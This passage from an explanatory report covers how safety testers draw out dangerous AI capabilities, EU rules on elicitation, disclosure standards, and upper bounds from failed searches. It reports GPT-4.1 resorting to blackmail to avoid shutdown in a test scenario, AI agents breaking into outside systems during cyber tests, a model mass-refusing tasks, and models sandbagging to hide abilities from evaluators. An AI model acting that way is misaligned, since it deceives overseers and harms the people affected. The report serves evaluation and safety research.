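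This split works well for a large set of questions. A quarter of the 322 virology questions that OpenAI gave Astra is about 80, and if a model has a 50% chance on each, the standard error of its score is 5.6 percentage points. But a quarter of the 40 tasks in Cybench is ten, which raises the standard error to 16 points. With so few tasks, the split still removes the bias from tuning, but the score is too imprecise for most thresholds. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks in each group matters more. A tester with few private hacking tasks could tune on public ones and keep all the private ones for the final score, though a prompt that suits the public tasks may not suit the private ones.

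Testers should also log each change to the prompt, the reason for it and its effect. The network adds that they should record which company runs the model. Several companies may offer the same open model, and some run it with a shorter context window or with its numbers rounded to save memory. An outside tester who gets a degraded copy could wrongly conclude that the model itself is weak. Comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores can reveal the problem.

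The network's guide mainly covers tests in which software or a judge model grades answers to questions. It leaves tests of agents to other publications, although it says many of its practices apply to them too. The largest documented gaps were in hacking and came from tests of agents.

### Automatic prompt search

The network lets evaluators use a language model to improve their prompts. An automatic prompt search usually works like this:

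1. A language model writes several candidate instructions.
2. The model under test attempts the tuning tasks with each of them.
3. Software scores the results.
4. The writing model receives the best instructions with their scores, and sometimes records of failed runs, and writes new candidates.
5. The search repeats until the score stops rising or the money runs out, and the tester then runs the winning instruction on the final tasks.

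The best instruction Yang and colleagues found in their 2023 search scored 8.4 points higher on school mathematics than "Let's think step by step". Wei and colleagues reported a gain for hacking agents in 2025, but their result doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting the prompt.

Commercial tools now automate this kind of work. Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, reviewed a Claude Code plugin whose "hill-climb" command revises an application to score better on a test. When he tried the plugin on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant, it asked him to choose a failure to test for before he had read them. He thinks evaluators should look at the data first. His objection applies to dangerous capability tests too, because a search raises whatever number the scoring software produces. The search may use its whole budget on formatting if the software rejects correct flags,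 or select a prompt that encourages cheating if the software accepts flags that the model found by cheating.

Testing many prompts costs little when tasks are short. Trying 32 prompts on 40 hacking tasks takes 1,280 runs, which would cost at most about $2,700 at $2.10 per run, the larger budget in the Cybench experiment by Kassianik and colleagues. The tester can halve this by starting with five tasks per prompt, dropping the worse half of the prompts, doubling the number of tasks for the rest, and continuing until four prompts have attempted all 40. This risks dropping a good prompt that scores poorly by chance in an early round. Very long tasks make testing many prompts much slower. Astra spent 41 hours on its browser attack, so trying just 20 prompts once each could take more than 800 hours of running time.

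A search also needs some successes to learn from. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 40 tasks with any of the prompts tried so far. The chance that a prompt produces no successes at all is

0.99^40 = 67%

Two thirds of the prompts would score zero, and the others would mostly score one by luck, so the search would have almost nothing to guide it. The same problem limited reinforcement learning on the password-locked mathematics models. Automatic search is therefore weakest when a dangerous ability is just beginning to appear, which is when a safety tester most needs it. Giving partial credit for each completed stage of an attack would help, because a prompt could then score higher without fully succeeding.

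Searching for better prompt wording can't supply a missing debugger or repair a broken connection. The best prompt found for one model also may not suit the next, so the tester has to plan for a new search with each release.

### Reading the transcripts

AISI found several hidden faults by analysing 6,390 transcripts, the full records of its agents' runs. Nine models from two developers had each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

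One model, which AISI calls B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The transcripts of those attempts were about 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted these refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve the tasks it had not engaged with.

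How much the refusals lowered the score depends on how they were distributed across tasks. If B4 had refused each attempt at random with 30% probability, the chance of ten refusals in a row on one task would be about six in a million, and its pass@10 would hardly have changed. If it had refused the same 30% of tasks every time, its pass@10 could not have exceeded 70%.

Other faults were harder to notice and would not have been visible in the pass rates. Three models began their tasks and later gave up, often asking for help or telling the user what to do. Whenever a model wrote a message without using a tool, the scaffold sent a reminder to continue, and these reminders filled the model's context window. Two reasoning models did very little reasoning even though AISI had set their reasoning to high.

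Testers can find a fault by reading a transcript, but they can't tell from it how much the score would rise without the fault. AISI notes that its data don't show which problems a different prompt or scaffold would fix. To find out, testers have to fix the fault and rerun the task, as in METR's procedure.

Thousands of long transcripts are too many to read by hand, so testers often use language models to scan them. The network recommends checking the scanner's labels against human labels on a sample. That check won't reveal transcripts that the scanner never received. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during cyber tests. Its automated search missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Those runs included a fourth incident.

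### Changing one sentence at a time

Reading a transcript may suggest that a sentence in the prompt caused a failure, but confirming this requires a controlled experiment. Prism, a research tool from 2026, automates such experiments. A lead agent states competing hypotheses. One subagent then proposes changes to the prompt, another runs each version, and a third compares the transcripts.

Prism's first published case study used a misbehaviour test in which the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail in about 70% of runs. Prism removed sentences that encouraged the model to work independently, to see whether they were partly responsible. It compared this version with the original prompt and with a placebo, which had a neutral sentence of similar length about the company's IT platform.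 Without the placebo, Prism couldn't have separated the effect of the removed sentences' meaning from the effect of a shorter prompt.

Removing the sentences didn't reduce blackmail. But small changes to the prompt led the model to use more indirect methods, such as asking a trusted ally to apply the pressure. The test counted blackmail only if the model mentioned the affair directly in an email to the executive, so a tester who looked only at the score could have concluded that a change of wording had made the model safer.

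The subagent that planned the changes also warned that if the text to be removed doesn't match the prompt exactly, down to the type of hyphen, the software changes nothing and gives no error. Every group then gets the same prompt, and the tester concludes that the wording has no effect. Before reporting that a phrase made no difference, testers should check that the prompts differed.

The case study measured a tendency, so it doesn't show whether Prism can narrow a gap in measured ability. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) also deals with tendencies. It recommends ways to design, run and report evaluations that test how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm "rather than measuring specific capabilities". Anthropic's warning that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it also applies to ability tests.

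Prism's method would be easy to adapt to measuring ability. A tester could run hacking tasks with the ordinary prompt, with a folk phrase added, and with a neutral sentence of the same length added instead. The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. Prism planned 40 for each version of the prompt. If a model succeeds about half the time, 40 independent runs per version would reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference four times out of five would take about 390 runs per version.

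## What do rules require on elicitation, and what do developers disclose?

The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires companies that sign it to test their most advanced models with "state-of-the-art" elicitation. That standard is hard to apply because the skill of elicitation is partly unwritten. Developers' reports often give outsiders too little detail to judge the elicitation. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared eight companies in November 2025, it found no mention of elicitation methods from five of them.

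### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and extra ones for models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to comply with the Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers dangerous capability evaluations.

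Appendix 3.2 of the chapter deals with elicitation. Companies must use techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The examples include prompt engineering, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and changes to how much computing the model uses during the test. The appendix also sets two minimum conditions:

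- The company must match the elicitation that relevant misuse actors could manage.
- It must match the model's expected use, for instance by testing with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those customers will have.

The company itself writes the risk scenarios that determine which misuse actors are relevant. The Code is much more specific about attacks on the companies. Its glossary describes the non-state attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack.

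The first condition would be quite demanding if similar numbers applied to misuse. Suppose such a group spent a tenth of its budget, €100,000, on running a model. The larger budget in the Cybench experiment by Kassianik and colleagues was $2.10 per attempt. At that price, the group could buy nearly 50,000 attempts even if a euro were worth only a dollar, or about 1,200 at each of 40 hacking tasks. A company that tried each task ten times would not have matched the group, though later attempts would add less and less.

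The Code's state-of-the-art requirement applies even if the attacker a company fears is an amateur. The company can include a plain prompt that imitates an inexperienced user, as AISI recommends, but it can't rely on that prompt alone.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators need suitable access to the model, including a helpful-only version if one exists, and enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs. They also need engineers who can find and fix bugs and refusals that might make the model look less capable than it is. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for testing, for most risks and methods.

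Twenty business days are four weeks, or 672 hours, which is too short to try even 20 prompts one after another on a task as long as Astra's browser attack. Evaluators would have to run some in parallel, so the computing budget matters as much as the deadline.

Companies must also bring in independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. One covers a model that is no riskier than an earlier model the company has already judged acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on suitable benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. A prompt tuned for the old model could make the new one look weaker than it is, which could exempt it from outside testing. The company is supposed to elicit both models' capabilities properly, but it could easily reuse the old prompt out of habit.

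### Who is bound, and enforcement so far

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can show that it does in another way.

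The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

The obligations took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In serious cases, it can restrict or recall a model. The Commission says technical discussions with companies are its first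 choice, and it may use the stronger powers if those discussions fail.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Some were about the safety of advanced models, and others were about copyright and transparency.

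The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' agents broke into outside organisations during the summer. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in these cases.

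A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the rules. Of Virkkunen's topics, external evaluation is the closest to elicitation, and asking who tested a model could lead to asking how well they tested it.

### Judging an unwritten art

The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". That definition works fairly well for a technology such as encryption, where a regulator can look up the strongest published methods. In elicitation, much of the forefront consists of private scaffolds, unpublished prompts and the habits of a few experienced testers, so a regulator can't easily compare a company's work with it.

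Published techniques are also an unreliable guide because one that helped last year's model may not help this year's. If a regulator required a checklist of techniques, a company could use an expert persona, a step-by-step instruction and a worked example, and still miss that its software was rejecting correct answers. Another company might get far better results from an unusual setup that isn't on any checklist.

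A regulator could instead examine how the company searched for a good setup. The Code's glossary supports this, since its examples of rigorous practice include repeating tests with prompts of different strength and inspecting the full records of runs. A company can give the AI Office its test code and elicitation techniques to show that its results are reproducible. These materials would help the AI Office see whether the company had found the faults that METR's procedure is designed to catch.

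The most direct check would be for a second team to try to beat the company's score, as METR has proposed. The AI Office could arrange this, because it can obtain access to models and commission independent evaluations. It might give outside testers 20 business days and a fixed computing budget, and limit them to methods that were available when the company ran its test. Without that limit, the company could look careless for not using a scaffold that didn't exist at the time.

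Even a better score might be luck. Suppose the company's setup solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks, once each, and the second team's solves 18. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40) = 0.107

or 10.7 percentage points. The observed difference is 15 points, only about 1.4 standard errors. The regulator should ask for more runs before concluding that the company's elicitation was poor. If the second team found that the company's prompt had left out the goal of the task, however, a few runs and a look at the transcripts might be enough.

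The AI Office couldn't do this for every test. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It would get more from its time by rechecking results just below a threshold, where a modest elicitation gap could change the decision.

### What eight companies disclosed

Before the Commission could enforce the Act, the Future of Life Institute compared what companies had reported about their models with the requirements of Appendix 3.2.

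| Company and model | Attempts and computing | Scaffolds and tools | Prompts and model versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five attempts at long virology questions; flexible token limits in cyber tests | Code editor and terminal in cyber tests; agent scaffolds in weapons-related tests | Prompts revised after studying failures; helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts at hacking tasks; repeated attempts at AI research tasks | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolds where relevant | Prompting and helpful-only versions where relevant |
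| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks; stated run times for AI research tasks | Scaffolds in cyber, AI research and deception tests | Open-ended and multi-turn prompts |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A company that says nothing about elicitation may still have done it carefully, but readers can't tell. Any low scores it reports are therefore very weak evidence about what its model can't do.

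Of the three fuller reports, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's usually state which technique was used for which kind of test. OpenAI says it used custom training, scaffolds and prompting where relevant, but the Future of Life Institute notes that its report doesn't specify which evaluations used which technique. A reader who sees a low score on a biology test therefore can't tell whether the model had a scaffold.

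The number of attempts a model gets at a task means little without the length of each attempt. For AI research tasks, Google DeepMind reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, and each set totals about 32 hours. Dividing the same total time into shorter runs gives the model more fresh starts but less time in each run to finish difficult work.

None of the eight entries includes an estimate of how much the score might rise with better elicitation. That estimate would be the most useful item for anyone comparing a score with a threshold, but also the hardest to produce.

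OpenAI has since given more detail about some tests of GPT-6 Astra, including the scaffold and the hours of work behind the browser attack. It warns that Astra's results are lower bounds, so they probably understate the model's capabilities, but the warning doesn't include an estimate of how much. Anthropic has disclosed which versions of Mythos 5.1 outside evaluators received, but readers would also need to know the prompt and scaffold.

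### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should report about their chemical and biological benchmarks, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report earns one point for each of the 28 criteria it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

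Three criteria deal with elicitation. For full credit on all three, a developer has to report:

- which versions of the model it tested, and how their ability differs from the released version's if it tested only other versions
- which safeguards were active, and how hard the testers tried to get round them
- how the testers prompted the model, what tools, scaffold and fine-tuning they used, and what limits they set on time or tokens

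The third criterion is the most demanding. A bare list of methods for each test earns half a point. A full point requires the sampling settings (such as temperature), an account of how the testers designed the prompts and, if possible, example prompts. If the Future of Life Institute described GPT-5's report correctly, the report didn't specify which methods each test used, so it would probably miss even the half point for some tests.

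The first criterion matters because a helpful-only model isn't always more capable than the version with safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that training a model not to refuse may also make it less capable. A developer that tested only the helpful-only model could therefore understate what the released model can do.

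Another criterion covers how results change when testers change the setup. In an invented example, a model scores 47.3% with standard elicitation, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% when the testers also raise its limits and keep the best of five answers. Reporting all three scores comes close to estimating the elicitation gap, since it shows whether the score is still rising. But the last step changes two things at once, so a reader couldn't tell whether the higher limits or the repeated attempts produced the extra 11 points.

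STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. Its example of a good answer for the third criterion includes "Expert Role-Playing", which means telling the model that it is a senior research scientist. In trials by Basil and colleagues, expert personas did not reliably improve performance on hard science questions. A developer could therefore earn full credit for describing such a prompt in detail, even if the prompt did not improve the model's performance.

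Full disclosure would still help in that case, because a reader who knows the evidence on personas could discount the prompt. But the criterion doesn't specifically require developers to list the prompts that failed. Without that list, a reader can't tell whether the testers chose the persona after a fair comparison or copied it from somewhere.

### Disclosure in academic papers

Gringras and Salahshoor measured disclosure on a much larger scale, in academic papers rather than developers' safety reports. They identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models on work in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They could obtain machine-readable full text for 4,766 of them.

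A DeepSeek model read those papers and recorded whether each one disclosed six features: the prompting strategy, whether reasoning was on, the level of reasoning effort, the tools, the scaffold, and whether several agents worked together. A feature counted only if it applied to the model being evaluated.

Papers disclosed prompting strategy most often (71.9%) and tool use least often (5.6% of papers on models that could use tools). Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, disclosed every feature that applied. That share rose from 0.6% of papers published in 2023 to 3.0% of those published in the first months of 2026.

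The 71.9% is based on yes-or-no scores, which Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge can't measure prompt quality, including the choice of worked examples and the use of role prompts. A paper that says it used an expert persona gets the same passing score as one that tuned its prompt carefully on separate tasks. A paper can also describe its strategy without printing the prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, which found that only 49.1% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the exact prompt.

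About half of the full-text papers were medical, and many tested a model through an ordinary chat window. Developers' safety teams have more reason to document a scaffold, so these rates shouldn't be applied to system cards. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a different measure for developers, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose average score recently fell from 58 to 40. The index covers much more than testing, so the fall doesn't show that developers disclose less about elicitation.

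### What to keep secret, and from whom

Some elicitation details could help an attacker. A prompt that reliably gets past a model's refusals is useful to anyone who wants to misuse the model, and a sample answer from a bioweapons test might be dangerous in itself. Companies also treat some scaffolds and training methods as trade secrets.

Publishing the test tasks creates a different problem, because developers can then train on them, either deliberately or by collecting them from the web with other data. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tried several versions of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, though not in safety tests. They also mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. The risk of gaming is a reason to hide some tasks from developers as well as the public. The Code partly addresses this risk by barring companies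 from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission.

Neither argument applies to most of what a reader needs. An attacker gains very little from learning that a company made ten attempts per task, set a limit of two million tokens and counted refusals as failures. Disclosing that a prompt used a generic persona or asked the model to check its work isn't dangerous either. Companies could publish all of this and still withhold working jailbreaks and hazardous questions.

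McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the remaining sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. A developer that does this loses no credit under STREAM for leaving the details out of the public version. The value of this arrangement depends on the body's access and expertise. An outsider can use the prompts and transcripts to check that the instructions stated the goal and that the testers dealt with refusals and broken tools, but has to run the model to find out whether another prompt would have worked better.

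## Can a failed search for a dangerous capability support an upper bound?

A failed search can support an upper bound on what a certain kind of attacker could get out of a model, if the testers searched much harder than the attacker will. It can't show that the model lacks the ability. Some safety reports still use failed searches to "rule out" a level of danger. Later results haven't clearly disproved any of the recent claims, but one came into doubt within two weeks.

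### The sceptical argument

The case against upper bounds has three steps:

1. The number of possible prompts and scaffolds is far too large to search. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^150 different prompts of 50 words.
2. Testers try a few dozen setups, or perhaps a few thousand with automatic search.
3. A failure therefore shows only that those setups failed.

Barnett and Thiergart add that testers have no principled way to tell when their elicitation is as good as it can be. A team that makes no progress for a month may have reached the model's limit or run out of ideas.

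The search space is smaller in practice than the number of possible prompts suggests, because most of them are gibberish and strong models usually respond in much the same way to prompts that mean the same thing. A few hundred sensible prompts may therefore capture most of the effect of wording. But they won't show what a model could do with a debugger that the testers didn't supply or a scaffold that nobody has invented.

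Barnett and Thiergart also point out that models can learn from the text in their context. A model that is half-competent at each part of an attack might pick up the rest from a manual or from its own mistakes during a long run. Testers who measured each part separately would struggle to predict this.

Deliberate concealment is even harder to rule out. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes models and evaluators by which inputs they can tell apart. A model that can make every distinction its evaluator makes, and has accurate information about how the evaluator perceives things, can answer exactly as a less discerning model would. An evaluator who sees only the answers can't tell the two models apart. A model can't imitate a more discerning one, however, because it has to answer any two inputs it can't distinguish in the same way, and a thorough evaluator will notice. Mahran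 concludes that inferring inability from behaviour alone requires assuming that the model is cooperating.

The proof covers only perfect imitation, and a real model might make mistakes. It also allows the model any response that its perceptions permit, even one the model couldn't work out. If the agent under test is the bare model, Mahran counts a fine-tuned version as a different agent, so the result leaves open whether further training could expose the ability.

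Developers make an inability argument when they claim that a model couldn't carry out a dangerous action even if it were motivated and nothing stood in its way. According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), the argument can be direct, based on the model's failures at the action itself, or indirect, based on its lack of a skill the action requires. Both kinds depend on the model doing its best in the test.

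*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is nearly as sceptical. It describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability, though "yet" leaves room for better methods. Barnett and Thiergart think no amount of extra testing will help as long as evaluators judge a model only by its observed behaviour.

### What 300 failures prove

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts at a hacking task and all of them fail. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

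p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

When every attempt has failed, the rule of three approximates an upper limit on the success rate by dividing three by the number of attempts. Doctors have the same problem when estimating the risk of surgical complications that haven't happened yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 medical paper that recommends reporting an upper limit on that risk, because seeing no cases doesn't mean there is no risk.

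A success rate under 1% can still be dangerous because an attacker can retry. If the true rate is 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that the tester's 300 attempts all fail, but an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. At $2.10 per attempt, the larger budget in the Cybench experiment described earlier, those 500 attempts would cost about $1,050.

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same 22% for a tester who stops after 299 failures. In that case, the tester's conclusion that the rate is below 1% would be correct, but concluding that it is zero would be a mistake.

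The upper limit on an attacker's chance of success falls slowly as the tester makes more attempts.

| Tester's attempts, all failures | Upper limit on success per attempt | Upper limit on the chance of success in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 14,200 | 0.02% | 10% |

If a tester makes as many attempts as the attacker and never succeeds, the tester can conclude only that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is probably below 95%. To lower that limit to 10%, the tester needs about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker.

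Real tests are often near the top of this table. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never finished Doing Life, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network with extra defences, in ten attempts. The upper limit on its success rate is therefore 26%. Sol also solved none of nine "Elite" challenges that Irregular set, so the limit for challenges of that kind is 28%.

A tester can learn more from how far the model got. In three of its ten attempts at Doing Life, Sol reached step 21 of 23. A model that gets stuck at step 3 every time would have the same success rate of zero, but it would be much further from succeeding.

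Spreading the attempts over many tasks can hide an ability that the model has on only a few of them. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 30 tasks and all 300 fail, the 1% limit applies to the average success rate across the tasks. The model could have a 20% chance of success on one task and none on the other 29, for an average of 0.7%. Ten attempts at that one task would miss the ability about 11% of the time.

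### Attackers don't search at random

The calculation also assumes that the tester and the attacker draw their attempts from the same distribution. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 lets the model succeed half the time, and the rest never work. A tester who tries 300 random prompts once each will see no successes 86% of the time, and will then correctly report a success rate below 1%. An attacker who finds the working prompt will succeed within five attempts 97% of the time.

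The attacker can find that prompt by reading the record of each failure and correcting what went wrong, as Glazunov and Brand did when they noticed that Meta's prompt had left out the goal. The attacker can also skip the search and copy a working prompt or scaffold that someone else has published, so the tester has to account for the best searcher who is likely to share.

The tester's attempts may not be independent either. If the scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions, all 300 attempts fail for the same reason and provide little more evidence than one. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model can do a task, and a 10% chance that some undetected fault would make every attempt fail. After any number of failures, the chance that the model can do the task is still at least

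(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

To lower that figure, the tester has to read the transcripts, change the setup or ask another team to try, because more attempts with the same setup can't lower it.

### Bounding an attacker

Safety decisions rarely require proof that no possible prompt would work. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI risk research group Redwood Research, describes human-bounding elicitation, which aims to put an upper bound on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. A group of testers, called a red team, plays the adversary. If the team is at least as capable as the real adversaries and still fails, the real adversaries should fail too.

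Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists likely to try to misuse a model. Working 40 hours a week, that team would put in 16,000 hours in four weeks. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle for misuse, and agree that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs. But they doubt that evaluators could match a state, partly because a state's abilities are secret.

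The statistics above suggest that equal effort isn't enough, so evaluators also need advantages that attackers lack, such as helpful-only models, fine-tuning and the developer's own knowledge. If this access makes each of the tester's attempts about 28 times as likely to succeed as an attacker's, and the tester fails in as many attempts as the attacker would make, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls to about 10%. The EU's requirement to match relevant misuse actors is therefore a rather low minimum for ruling out a capability.

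The weakest premise is that the advantage will last. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer releases its weights, the numbers that make up the model, since attackers can then fine-tune it as well. Better scaffolds may also appear after the test. Redwood Research concedes that no red team is more competent than the whole open-model community, but argues that the team can read the same published methods as a lone terrorist. This argument holds only if the developer repeats the test as methods improve and can still withdraw the model, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

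### Letting other teams try to beat the score

A red team may share its employer's habits, including its prompting folklore. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) of Palisade tried opening the search to anyone by running AI tracks at two hacking competitions, with $7,500 in prizes.

For the first event, they chose 20 challenges hard enough that they expected one of Palisade's existing agents to solve about half. That agent solved 14. Four of the seven agents in the competition solved 19, including a second Palisade agent, built on Claude Code. The standings don't list the underlying models, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than from how the teams used them.

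One participant scored 19 after working on the agent's design for 17 hours, matching a team that had spent about 500 hours. The participant had adjusted the prompts to stop the model from guessing flags, make it inspect each task before choosing a strategy, and point it to tools it could use easily. These changes were specific instructions about the work rather than threats or flattery, but nobody tested how much each one affected the score.

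The second event had 62 challenges. The 500-hour team's agent solved 20 and Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five, although the two had tied a week earlier. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade hadn't built its scaffold for that. If only Palisade had run the test, the best result would have been five, a quarter of what the 500-hour team's agent solved.

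An open competition can support an upper bound only if the best searchers take part. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that work on AI for hacking, and none accepted, though another startup asked to join. Criminals and intelligence agencies have good reasons not to enter. An evaluator also couldn't safely publish detailed bioweapons tasks and offer a prize for the best solution, so this method would be most useful for cyber tests.

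### What unusual situations might unlock

Redwood Research's other category, generalization-bounding elicitation, aims to put an upper bound on how dangerously the model itself might behave if some input during deployment unlocked an ability it didn't show in testing. The most worrying case is a model that sandbags during evaluation and stops sandbagging once deployed. A red team that outperforms every human attacker could still miss this, because the model might use its abilities better than any person could draw them out.

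The first of two methods Redwood Research considers for this is to prompt a helpful-only model. This works if the training that made the model helpful also removed anything that would make it underperform on the test. If that training included some dangerous tasks, a general reluctance to cause harm would probably show up, and the developer could remove it. But sandbagging on only a few strategically important tasks might never show up in training.

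The developer would then need separate evidence that such targeted sandbagging is unlikely. It could show that the model can't come up with sandbagging strategies, that its scores follow the trend from earlier models, or that it doesn't fail easy tasks while solving hard ones. Redwood Research thought that models at the time couldn't sandbag in this way. That is harder to assume now that Apollo Research has reported sandbagging by Muse Spark.

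The second method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill, which recovered most of the hidden ability in many of the experiments with password-locked models. This relies on the model also sandbagging on the training tasks, so that training can correct it. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model sandbags on only one. There is a 50% chance that this task ends up in the test set, in which case the model is never trained on it.

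Training also assumes that good work can be recognised, which I think is its weakest premise. People can't demonstrate or reliably grade a strategy they have never thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that discovers new types of security flaw, for which no training examples exist. Even on ordinary tasks, imitating people may not bring out a model's best performance. On one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did.

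Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations, but a model could avoid the promising strategies so that training never rewards them. Redwood Research thinks that overseers could often prevent this by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model follows it. But overseers would have to think of the strategy first, and tests on deliberately handicapped models can't show whether they would, because those tests only measure recovery up to a level that researchers have already seen.

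The two categories call for different evidence. Tests by a strong red team on a helpful-only model may be enough for a company worried about amateurs using its chatbot, but they leave out the main danger if the company is worried about the model acting on its own.

### Safety margins and distant tasks

A company can allow for imperfect elicitation by acting before the measured score reaches the threshold. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its ordinary safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Google DeepMind described an alert threshold meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In April 2026, it added another kind of capability level to its framework for some areas.

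The margin has to be larger than the elicitation gap, and the company doesn't know how large that gap is. A margin of ten points would have covered most of the differences between scaffolds in the 2026 coding tests described earlier, but it would have been far too small in 2024, when a better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflow tests by more than 60 points.

A margin can also shrink quickly. Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete tasks that take a person 64 hours, and the current model's measured time horizon is 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the company seems to have eight months before a model reaches the danger threshold. But if better elicitation would raise the current model's measured horizon to 32 hours, the company has only four months.

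Barnett and Thiergart object that using a margin means assuming warning signs will come first. Companies hope that a model will show a weaker, related ability well before the dangerous one, but both may appear together. An advance in elicitation could cause this by improving performance on the easy and hard tasks at the same time.

The margin is most convincing when a model fails at tasks far easier than the dangerous one. A model that can't use a command line won't hack a bank, whatever phrase the tester adds to the prompt, and a better scaffold would have to fix dozens of weaknesses. The argument's weakest premise is that models gain abilities in the order people expect. Models can be superhuman at one part of a task and poor at another that people find easier, and an attacker can do the part the model does badly. The argument also won't hold for long, because improving models soon solve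 the easier tasks.

### How much unused ability is there?

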